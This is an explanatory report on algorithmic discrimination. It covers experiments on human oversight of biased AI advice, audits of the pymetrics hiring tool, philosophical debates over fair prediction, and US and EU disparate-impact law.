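When the mark was too harsh, the remaining error was 22% larger if teachers thought an AI had given the mark. That figure adjusts for the teachers' subject, region and other characteristics. The simple averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the mark was too lenient, whether teachers thought it came from an AI made no statistically detectable difference.

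Teachers who thought a harsh AI was competent tended to leave larger errors uncorrected. Goulas and colleagues suggest that people may read strictness as a sign of competence. But the researchers asked about competence only after the teachers had given their marks, so the teachers may have been justifying those marks.

The result matters for inequality if a marking system is harsh towards one group more often than another. Suppose an AI marks 30% of pupils in group A and 10% in group B three points too low. Without review, pupils in group A lose an average of 0.9 points and those in group B lose 0.3, a gap of 0.6. If reviewers leave 1.4 of the three points uncorrected, as they roughly did with a colleague's mark, the gap falls to 0.28. If they leave 1.7, as the adjusted effect of the AI label implies, it falls to 0.34. Review would then remove nearly half of the gap, compared with just over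 half if reviewers treated the AI like a colleague.

Real reviewers may do worse than these teachers, because they do not normally have a list of the correct answers. They may also do better, because these teachers knew that their decisions would not affect any real pupil's grade.

### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight of AI advice that favoured some groups. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants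 who had done well.

About a third of the professionals decided without recommendations. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that used age, education, income and an interview score. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" model that also used sex and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair model was neutral only in that it ignored sex and nationality. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

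Participants followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model it turned into a preference for men. The generic model also led participants to discriminate against Italians. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

The professionals did not follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by following the advice more closely. Their loose adherence weakened the influence of the generic and fair models equally. Their own preferences about sex and nationality affected their choices about as much with a model as without one.

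The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this for overseers who have the same information as the model. It also casts doubt on Article 14's emphasis on awareness, since participants who had just read a warning about discrimination did not discount the advice. Longer training might work better. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

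Allegheny County's child-welfare workers made less unequal decisions than their tool would have made alone, but they had information about the caller's allegations that the tool lacked. An agency that wants oversight to change outcomes should therefore give reviewers relevant information that the model doesn't have, and time to use it. It should also record their overrides by group so that people can check whether reviewers are correcting the model's bias or adding their own.

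### What a pooled audit misses

Testing a model in use can reveal a disparity that neither its developers nor its overseers have noticed, if the test divides the data in the right way. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined a hiring tool from the company pymetrics. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the employer's current staff from other players, then uses it to decide which applicants to recommend. Employers usually reject the rest. The company tries to remove bias from every model.

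The Stanford-led researchers had records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. They applied the *four-fifths rule*, which American regulators use to decide when a selection process needs scrutiny. A process fails the test if a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant.

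Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The second rate is 90% of the first, so the tool passes, as the company's own researchers had found. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, about one in ten failed for Black applicants and one in twenty for Asian applicants.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
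| Positions that failed the test | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had treated the group like the most selected one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

These figures cover only positions with at least 30 applicants who reported their race. They are corrected for the number of tests, since some of the hundreds of positions would fail by chance. Without the correction, 17.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants.

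Pooling can hide such disparities by diluting them. Suppose ten jobs attract equal numbers of Black and white applicants. Nine jobs select 60% of both groups, and the tenth selects 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. The overall rates are 60% and 58%, so the pooled audit finds almost no disparity. Pooling can even hide a disparity that exists in every job, as in the following invented example.

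| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Ratio of Black to white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 240 of 600 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Warehouse worker | 160 of 200 (80%) | 360 of 600 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs pooled | 400 of 800 (50%) | 420 of 800 (52.5%) | 1.05 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths test, yet the pooled figures slightly favour Black applicants because most of them applied for the job that selects more people. Pooling can also create a gap, as it did in the invented Kentucky example.

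New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's guidance allows a vendor to supply data from several employers, and that its example calculation appears to merge all the data. They recommend auditing each position separately. An auditor who followed the city's example could report no bias in the pymetrics tool even with correct arithmetic.

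Even a separate audit of each position can miss that some people are rejected for every position they apply to. An employer looking only at its own applicants cannot see this. Among people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10% received no recommendation. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if the four decisions were unrelated, only about 3% of people would be rejected all four times. Repeated rejection was also more common than chance would produce in a more careful comparison that uses each position's actual rejection rate. The models assess the same stored game results for almost a year, so a person rejected by one model is more likely to be rejected by the next.

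Only about 40% of applicants in the study reported their race, and the researchers did not know who would have been good at the job or whom employers eventually hired. A failed test therefore shows a disparity in recommendations but not its cause, which could be any of those described earlier, including a real difference in the predicted outcome. An audit also doesn't change anyone's chances of getting a job until an employer or vendor acts on it. Amsterdam's test in use had an effect because the city had decided beforehand to stop if the model proved biased.

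### Changing what surrounds the model

Sometimes an agency can reduce the problem that the model predicts. Some defendants miss court because they forget the date. In *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) tested two remedies in New York City. A clearer summons form reduced missed appearances by 13%, and text-message reminders by 21%. In *Automated reminders reduce incarceration for missed court dates* (2025), Chohlas-Wood and colleagues sent reminders to a random subset of 5,709 public defender clients in California. Missed dates led to arrest warrants for 9.7% of clients who got reminders and 12.1% of those who did not, and to jail for 5.2% and 6.6% respectively.

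The evidence that reminders change outcomes is stronger than the evidence for reweighting or oversight, because the researchers counted warrants and days in court instead of a model's errors. It is less clear whether reminders narrow gaps between groups. Suppose 24% of group A and 12% of group B would miss court, and reminders cut both rates by a fifth. The rates fall to 19.2% and 9.6%, and the gap shrinks from 12 percentage points to 9.6. If people in group A are less likely to have a working phone, the gap may shrink less or even grow. The court must also update its risk scores. A model trained before the reminders would still predict 24% for group A, and judges who relied on it would detain people for a risk that the court had already reduced.

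Adding capacity can reduce unequal outcomes when a model decides who gets something useful. Suppose 200 equally sick patients, half from each of two groups, need places in a care programme, and a biased model ranks one group higher. With 100 places, 65 might go to the favoured group and 35 to the other, a gap of 30 percentage points. With 200 places, everyone gets one, so the biased ranking no longer affects who is admitted. A smaller expansion may widen the gap, however. If the programme had started with 20 places and given 18 to the favoured group, the gap would have been 16 points, and expanding to 100 places would have raised it to 30.

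In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) used German data on people at risk of long-term unemployment to compare expanding an agency's capacity with improving its predictions. They found that a small increase in the number of people an agency can help usually reaches more of the worst-off than a similarly small improvement in the model, except when the model predicts almost nothing or almost everything. They measured how many of the worst-off an agency reaches but did not measure gaps between social groups.

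For penalties, extra capacity can do harm. If Amsterdam had hired more investigators and lowered the threshold to keep them busy, they would have visited more people who had done nothing wrong. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, proposed using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Anyone flagged by mistake would then receive an unnecessary letter. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, suggests concentrating on preventing fraud. Both ideas are plausible, but neither has evidence comparable to that from the reminder trials.

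An agency that still wants to use a model can run a randomized trial before adopting it everywhere. The trials in Wisconsin's bail court and Colorado's child-welfare offices show this is practical. Amsterdam's pilot was not randomized, and accounts of it differ. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If the city had randomly sent half the applications to caseworkers, it could have learned whether the model was more or less biased than they were with similar applicants.

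The trial would have needed far more applications, though. Suppose the city had divided 1,600 applications equally between the model and the caseworkers, half of the applicants were women, and 15% of people in every group were wrongly flagged. The margin of error on the change in the gap between women and men would be about seven percentage points. Reducing it to two points would take nearly 20,000 applications, or about three years at the pilot's pace. Several cities could finish sooner by sharing a trial. They would have to measure the gap within each city and then average the results, because pooling the raw counts could hide or create a gap, as it does in hiring.

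## Whether unequal outcomes from a neutral model are unjust or unlawful

A city like Amsterdam could run a randomized trial to measure how much of a gap its model causes. It would still have to decide whether the gap is wrong, and people who agree on the measurements can disagree about that. Legal tests overlap only partly with the moral arguments.

### The case for the model

People who defend a model with unequal results often argue that its predictions reflect real differences in risk between groups, that it treats people who pose equal risks equally, and that it did not cause the differences, which came from schools, housing, policing or older injustices. They conclude that the model is not at fault.

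The first claim is false for some models and can't be checked for others. The hospital software predicted real differences in patients' costs, but it ranked Black patients below equally sick white patients. The available records on reoffending show arrests, so nobody knows how much of a predicted difference in risk reflects a difference in crime.

The second claim is true only relative to the information the model has. A bank that scores applicants by postal district treats people with equal scores equally, but it refuses a careful borrower in one district and accepts a risky one in another.

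The third claim is usually true when an agency first installs a model, but it can become less true with use, as in Coate and Loury's example, where low expectations discourage a group from training.

Even if all three claims hold, the conclusion applies only to the model. A blameless prediction can still contribute to an unjust outcome, and the philosopher who made the best-known case for the model accepts this.

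### People, coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines randomly giving each person a coin and randomly assigning them to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor uses that number as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 50%.

Room A has 12 people with coins labeled 75% heads and 8 with coins labeled 12.5% heads. Room B has 10 people with coins labeled 60% heads and 10 with coins labeled 40% heads. If the coins land heads exactly as often as labeled, 10 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

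| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 69% | 52% |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 31% | 48% |

Hedden concludes that the predictor is perfectly fair, because it ignores the rooms, uses the only relevant fact, and is as accurate as possible. Yet it violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria he considers, including every form of equal error rates. The incompatibility theorems cannot explain these violations, since the base rates are equal. The violations occur because most coins in room A are easy to predict, while those in room B are close to even.

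Calibration within groups is the only criterion that the example doesn't rule out as a requirement of fairness. The example alone doesn't show that fairness requires it, so Hedden relies on a separate argument about a score's weight as evidence. He also thinks calibration is probably not enough for fairness.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues replied in *People Are Not Coins* (2022) that a defendant's risk score mostly describes how other people with similar records behaved, unlike a coin's label, which describes that coin. A defendant can therefore object that he is losing his liberty because of what strangers did. They argue that fairness criteria may be necessary for predictions drawn from a group even if they are unnecessary for predictions about one individual's own chances.

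Hedden had partly anticipated this. He replaces the coins with any calibrated predictor of human behaviour, such as a loan model, and again assigns people to rooms at random. The criteria can still fail without unfairness between the rooms. But race, unlike a randomly assigned room, has a history. In *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that worse predictions for a disadvantaged group can be objectionable in themselves. Past discrimination may be why some borrowers have thin credit files, whereas nobody wronged the people in room B by giving them coins close to even. A lender can also often collect better information about those borrowers, while no better information about the coins exists.

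The coin example therefore shows that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves. They could still be harmful when the groups are races or sexes, and Hedden acknowledges that they may be evidence of a problem.

Hedden advises deployers to keep the prediction accurate and correct injustice elsewhere. He draws an analogy to a congestion charge that falls hardest on poor drivers. A city could exempt them, but it could also charge everyone, which reduces traffic more, and cut income tax for low earners. The weakness of this advice is that the people who choose a model rarely control the other policies that could correct the injustice. A company that sells risk scores cannot reform bail, and a county cannot go back and improve the schools of a generation ago. Hedden concedes that when no better intervention is possible, there may be good reason to alter or abandon even a fair predictor.

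### Even-handed treatment of unequal records

Economists have usually measured discrimination by asking whether a decision would change if only the person's race or sex changed. J. Aislinn Bohren, Peter Hull and Alex Imas call this "direct discrimination" in *Systemic Discrimination*, first circulated in 2022. They use "systemic discrimination" for a gap between equally qualified people that arises because their other characteristics, such as criminal records or references, differ by group. An employer who treats identical CVs the same way can still pass on discrimination by other people who influenced what the CVs contain.

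This version of their criminal-record example uses invented numbers. Two groups each have 500 applicants who could do a job well. Police watch group B more closely, so 30% of its qualified applicants have a record, compared with 10% in group A. An employer rejects everyone with a record and hires every qualified person without one.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 500 |
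| Of these, no criminal record | 450 | 350 |
| Hired by an even-handed employer | 450 (90%) | 350 (70%) |
| Hired by an employer who also rejects a tenth of B's clean applicants | 450 (90%) | 315 (63%) |

A researcher who sent the first employer matched applications would find no discrimination, although a qualified member of B is 20 percentage points less likely to get the job. The second employer's gap is 27 points, of which 7 are direct and 20 systemic:

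total discrimination = direct discrimination + systemic discrimination

The split depends on which group's records the calculation starts from. If group B had A's records, the second employer's prejudice would lower B's result by 9 points instead of 7, so the difference in records would explain the other 18 points of the gap. Replacing this employer with a race-blind model that applied the same rule would remove the direct part and leave a gap of 20 points.

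The measure also depends on how "qualified" is defined. Unequal schooling counts as discrimination if "qualified" refers to the ability a person would have had with equal schooling, but not if it means able to do the job today. Choosing between these definitions is a moral decision, though economists can measure the gap under either one.

It is also not obvious what the employer should do about the 20 points. Dropping the record check can remove a systemic disparity but create a direct one, at least when people make the decisions. After American "ban the box" policies, some employers relied on racial stereotypes instead of records.

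### Compounding an earlier injustice

Deborah Hellman, a law professor, argues that an employer in this position has a moral reason to hesitate. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020), she gives the case of Amy, whose partner abuses her. Abused women are more likely to be killed, so an insurer that sets accurate prices will charge Amy more for life insurance, adding a financial harm to the danger she already faces.

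On this account, an actor compounds an injustice when it takes the injustice or its immediate effects as a reason for a decision that makes the victim's situation worse. The insurer does this to Amy, although it did not abuse her and its data are correct. Hellman extends the idea to an employer who rejects an applicant for poor skills that resulted from an unjustly underfunded school. More accurate data would not help Amy or the applicant, because the injustice lies in how the facts came about.

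A deployer should count this as a reason against the decision and weigh it against other reasons. It may settle only close cases, such as a choice between two nearly equal applicants. Hellman also asks developers to search for predictors with weaker links to past injustice, which can be hard to find. A lender might replace income with credit history, health and marital status, but discrimination at work can affect all of these. She believes the insurer should charge Amy the ordinary price. Legislation may be necessary, because a single insurer that did so might lose customers to its rivals. She cites a count of 42 American states that ban at least some insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

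Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that this is a separate wrong. He imagines a state that gives prisoners a personality test for violence before deciding on early release. One prisoner fails, but would have passed if he had not been abused as a child. The state has no interest in the abuse, and the trait would matter just as much if the abuse had never happened. Eidelson thinks the state owes this man what it owes anyone else who is equally badly off, equally responsible and equally dangerous. He thinks Amy's case seems worse because an insurer that profits from her abuse appears to accept it.

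This objection matters for models because many of their predictors, such as criminal history or past job performance, would still be useful in a just society. Hellman replied that she still sees a wrong in such cases and that she and her critic may have different intuitions. *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* raises the related doubts that some of the principle's appeal comes from a different duty and that, on some versions of the principle, using algorithms rarely compounds injustice.

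Eidelson objects to unequal outcomes because disadvantage that follows race or sex feeds stereotypes, discourages people from investing in skills, and cuts whole neighbourhoods off from jobs. Accurately selecting the best candidates prolongs this pattern, so on this view a deployer has a reason to select differently even if nobody was wronged in the past.

The two views differ on some applicants. An American lender might reject a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa because of a generalization about Black borrowers. She may have suffered no earlier injustice for the lender to compound, but rejecting her still adds to the pattern. The second view supports intervention only if it weakens the pattern. If easier loans lead to widespread defaults, as they can in Liu and colleagues' lending model, Eidelson's argument supports the stricter rule. A poor applicant from a group that is not disadvantaged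 may find this view unsatisfying, since he can be just as badly off as the people it helps and receive nothing. Eidelson accepts this consequence, and says that the reason for helping some people and not others is the effect on society.

### Changing the response to risk

Mayson (2019) argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* that the problem lies in prediction itself. Any forecast assumes that the future will resemble the past, so if police arrested Black people more often in the past, an accurate forecast of arrests will rate them as higher risk. Removing race-related inputs or equalizing the outputs distorts the forecast. Returning to human judgement does not help, because judges also predict from the past, but less precisely and less transparently.

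Prejudice in past decisions can make a model's forecasts too harsh or too lenient toward a group, depending on which outcomes the records contain. If police search white drivers only on strong suspicion but search Black drivers on weak suspicion, their searches of Black drivers will more often find nothing. A model that learns from those searches and knows each driver's race may then underestimate how likely Black drivers are to carry contraband.

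Mayson's advice, which does not depend on the slogan, is that a court should predict only the events that matter, such as serious crime, and should not use a prediction to justify coercion if the available data cannot measure those events fairly. When the court can assess risk, it should respond with support instead of restraint whenever possible. For example, it can text reminders to a defendant who is likely to miss a court date instead of jailing him. The proposal is weakest for a defendant who seems likely to attack someone this week, because help with housing or treatment may work too slowly and the court must still decide whether to release him.

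Green also wants to look beyond the prediction, and tests the case for the model by imagining one that makes no errors. With the base rates in ProPublica's data, it would flag 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white ones, and would satisfy both calibration and equal error rates. But if the court detained everyone the model flagged, Black defendants would still go to jail more often, partly because of conditions that earlier discrimination had created.

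Green asks a deployer to begin with the inequality and consider the algorithm last:

1. Find out whether the groups' differences come from social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse.
2. Look for reforms that reduce the differences beforehand, such as better access to housing, or reduce the harm afterwards, such as detaining fewer people.
3. Ask whether an algorithm would help with those reforms. One that identifies criminal records eligible for expungement might.

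If neither concern in the first step applies, the ordinary tests of a model's fairness are appropriate. The approach is meant to make the base rates more equal or the errors less harmful, and it does not refute the incompatibility theorems.

In practice, a bail judge has no authority to build housing and must decide tonight's cases before any reform takes effect. The three steps give little guidance on which of two imperfect tools a court should use in the meantime. Green worries that risk tools delay deeper change by making detention look legitimate. That may be true, but there is little evidence for it.

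Hedden, Mayson and Green agree more than their language suggests. All three would often keep an accurate forecast and change the circumstances in which it is used. They differ most over what a deployer should do when that larger change isn't possible.

### Who is responsible

Scantamburlo and colleagues hold that a prediction model alone cannot be unfair. They argue that a modeller who builds equal approval rates into a score assumes the decision-maker will follow a fixed rule. If a bank also considers other factors, that assumption fails, and they conclude that the bank should usually adjust its decisions instead of the score.

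But in the hospital case, doctors who saw the scores could not easily have known how the developer's choice of label affected Black patients. It makes more sense to assign responsibility by what each party could have known and changed. The modeller controls the label and should disclose what it measures and for whom it is less accurate. The official decides when to override the model. The institution decides whether to use the model at all, what happens to people it flags, and how many places or investigators to pay for. An institution that buys a model without asking about the label shares the blame for that label.

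In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that fairness is a property of a whole institution, and that researchers wrongly attribute it to the algorithm alone. He would instead study the "algorithmic bureaucracy", which includes the software, the officials, the appeals process and the policy's goals.

Hiring software is his main example. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of no vendor that has let outsiders test whether the scores predict job performance. German journalists found that one video-interview tool scored the same applicant much higher when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool like that could pass every test that compares groups and still treat all applicants badly.

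Some disputes are also political. In 2016 Amazon offered free same-day delivery in neighbourhoods it had chosen on cost. Journalists found that a Black resident's chance of living somewhere with the service was less than half that of a white resident. Narayanan considers this unjust, but he doubts that any formula can determine how much of the country's history Amazon must repair and wants democratic debate to decide. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of bias reflect the decision-maker's interests because they treat bias as a departure from profit maximization. He would measure how automated decisions change people's welfare.

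There are two reasons not to abandon the narrower question. First, fixing a component sometimes works. A new label removed most of the hospital software's error, and Narayanan himself lists a few successes, including Amazon's decision to scrap a résumé screener that was biased against women. Second, he accepts statistical tests as diagnostics. The appeal to democratic debate has a more serious problem, because a majority may be content with a disparity that harms a minority. Anti-discrimination law exists partly to limit what majorities and markets may do.

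### The American test

American courts developed a rule about neutral practices half a century before anyone applied it to machine learning. In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2017) traces her principle to a 1969 appeal about a paper company's seniority system. The system effectively kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs, and the court held that it carried past discrimination into the present.

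Two years later, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the Supreme Court adopted a general rule that the Civil Rights Act covers employment practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. The company had confined Black employees at a power plant to its lowest-paid department. On the day the Act's employment provisions took effect in 1965, it began requiring new employees in the better departments to have a high-school diploma and pass two aptitude tests. In North Carolina, where the plant was located, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. White employees without diplomas were already doing the jobs well. The Court ruled unanimously for the Black workers.

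Congress wrote a version of this *disparate-impact* test into law in 1991. It has three stages:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity by race, sex, religion or national origin.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that an alternative with less impact would meet the same need and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

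For a hiring model, the four-fifths rule is a first check at stage one. At stage two, the employer needs evidence that the scores relate to the job, which Narayanan says vendors do not provide. At stage three, a worker might show that a different label or set of inputs predicts equally well with a smaller gap. Calibration is no defence at stage one, though it may help the employer at stage two.

The law also restricts how employers can correct unequal outcomes. The 1991 act forbids them to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex. *Race-Aware Algorithms* argues that some other ways of taking race into account when designing a model do not count as discrimination and need no special justification. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious college admissions has since made employers more cautious about relying on such arguments.

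Disparate-impact law has large gaps, and the risk tools that researchers have studied most are among the least covered. The law covers employment and housing, and regulators have long applied it to credit. But the Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a disparity alone does not violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. A defendant who can show only that a bail tool flags his group more often has no equal protection claim.

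### The federal retreat since 2025

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate-impact liability as far as possible. In it he argues that the doctrine pushes employers towards racial balancing and away from merit. The order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, began repealing regulations, and asked the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state versions of the doctrine.

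Federal agencies quickly cut back disparate-impact enforcement. The main regulator of national banks stopped examining them for disparate impact in July 2025. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates complaints from workers, told its staff to close disparate-impact cases by the end of September. In December the Justice Department removed the disparate-impact test from its rules for organizations it funds, which include many police departments and courts.

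An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and workers can still sue. The most closely watched case is *Mobley v. Workday*, brought by a job applicant who says that the company's screening software contributed to more than 100 rejections. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the claim proceed on the theory that a software vendor can act as an employer's agent. In May 2025, after the executive order, she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join an age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, but they show that a vendor may be held responsible for its model even when an employer uses the predictions to make the decisions.

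Several states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. California's rules on automated employment decisions took effect in October 2025, and New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules that December. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. She alleged that its model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at an applicant's college. Using colleges this way raises the same problem as using postal districts.

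A second executive order, in December 2025, directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. It singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, on the ground that the law might force models to produce false results. This legal argument rests on the first premise of the case for the model. It has some force against a rule that requires equal scores, but much less against a test like the one in *Griggs*, which lets an employer keep an accurate model by showing that the job requires it and that no suitable alternative does less harm.

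### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union law calls the same idea *indirect discrimination*. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, an apparently neutral rule is unlawful if it puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Similar directives cover sex and, in employment, age, disability, religion and sexual orientation.

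A Bulgarian case from 2015 shows how the test works. An electricity company, CHEZ, placed its meters about 1.7 metres above the ground in most places, but at six or seven metres in a mainly Roma district, where customers could not read them. The company said it did this to prevent tampering. The EU's Court of Justice accepted that preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, but told the Bulgarian court to check whether less harmful measures would work and, even if none would, whether the burden on residents was out of proportion to the benefit. A shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma could bring the claim because the practice harmed her too.

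That last check could make the European test stricter. Eidelson distinguishes weak rules, which require a company to show only that a practice best serves its ordinary goals, from strong rules, which also require the benefit to be large enough to justify the harm. European law has a strong rule, at least on paper, while American courts have disagreed about how much "business necessity" requires. A lender with an accurate but unequal model would satisfy a weak rule by proving that the model is the most profitable one available, but under a strong rule a court could ask the lender to give up some profit.

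Hellman's principle favours laws that go further than the American ones, because it requires weighing the harm even when a practice is useful. European claimants face a different obstacle. Many European countries collect little data on ethnicity, so a person may have a strong right against an unequal model but no figures to show that it is unequal. The directives also do little about policing and sentencing.
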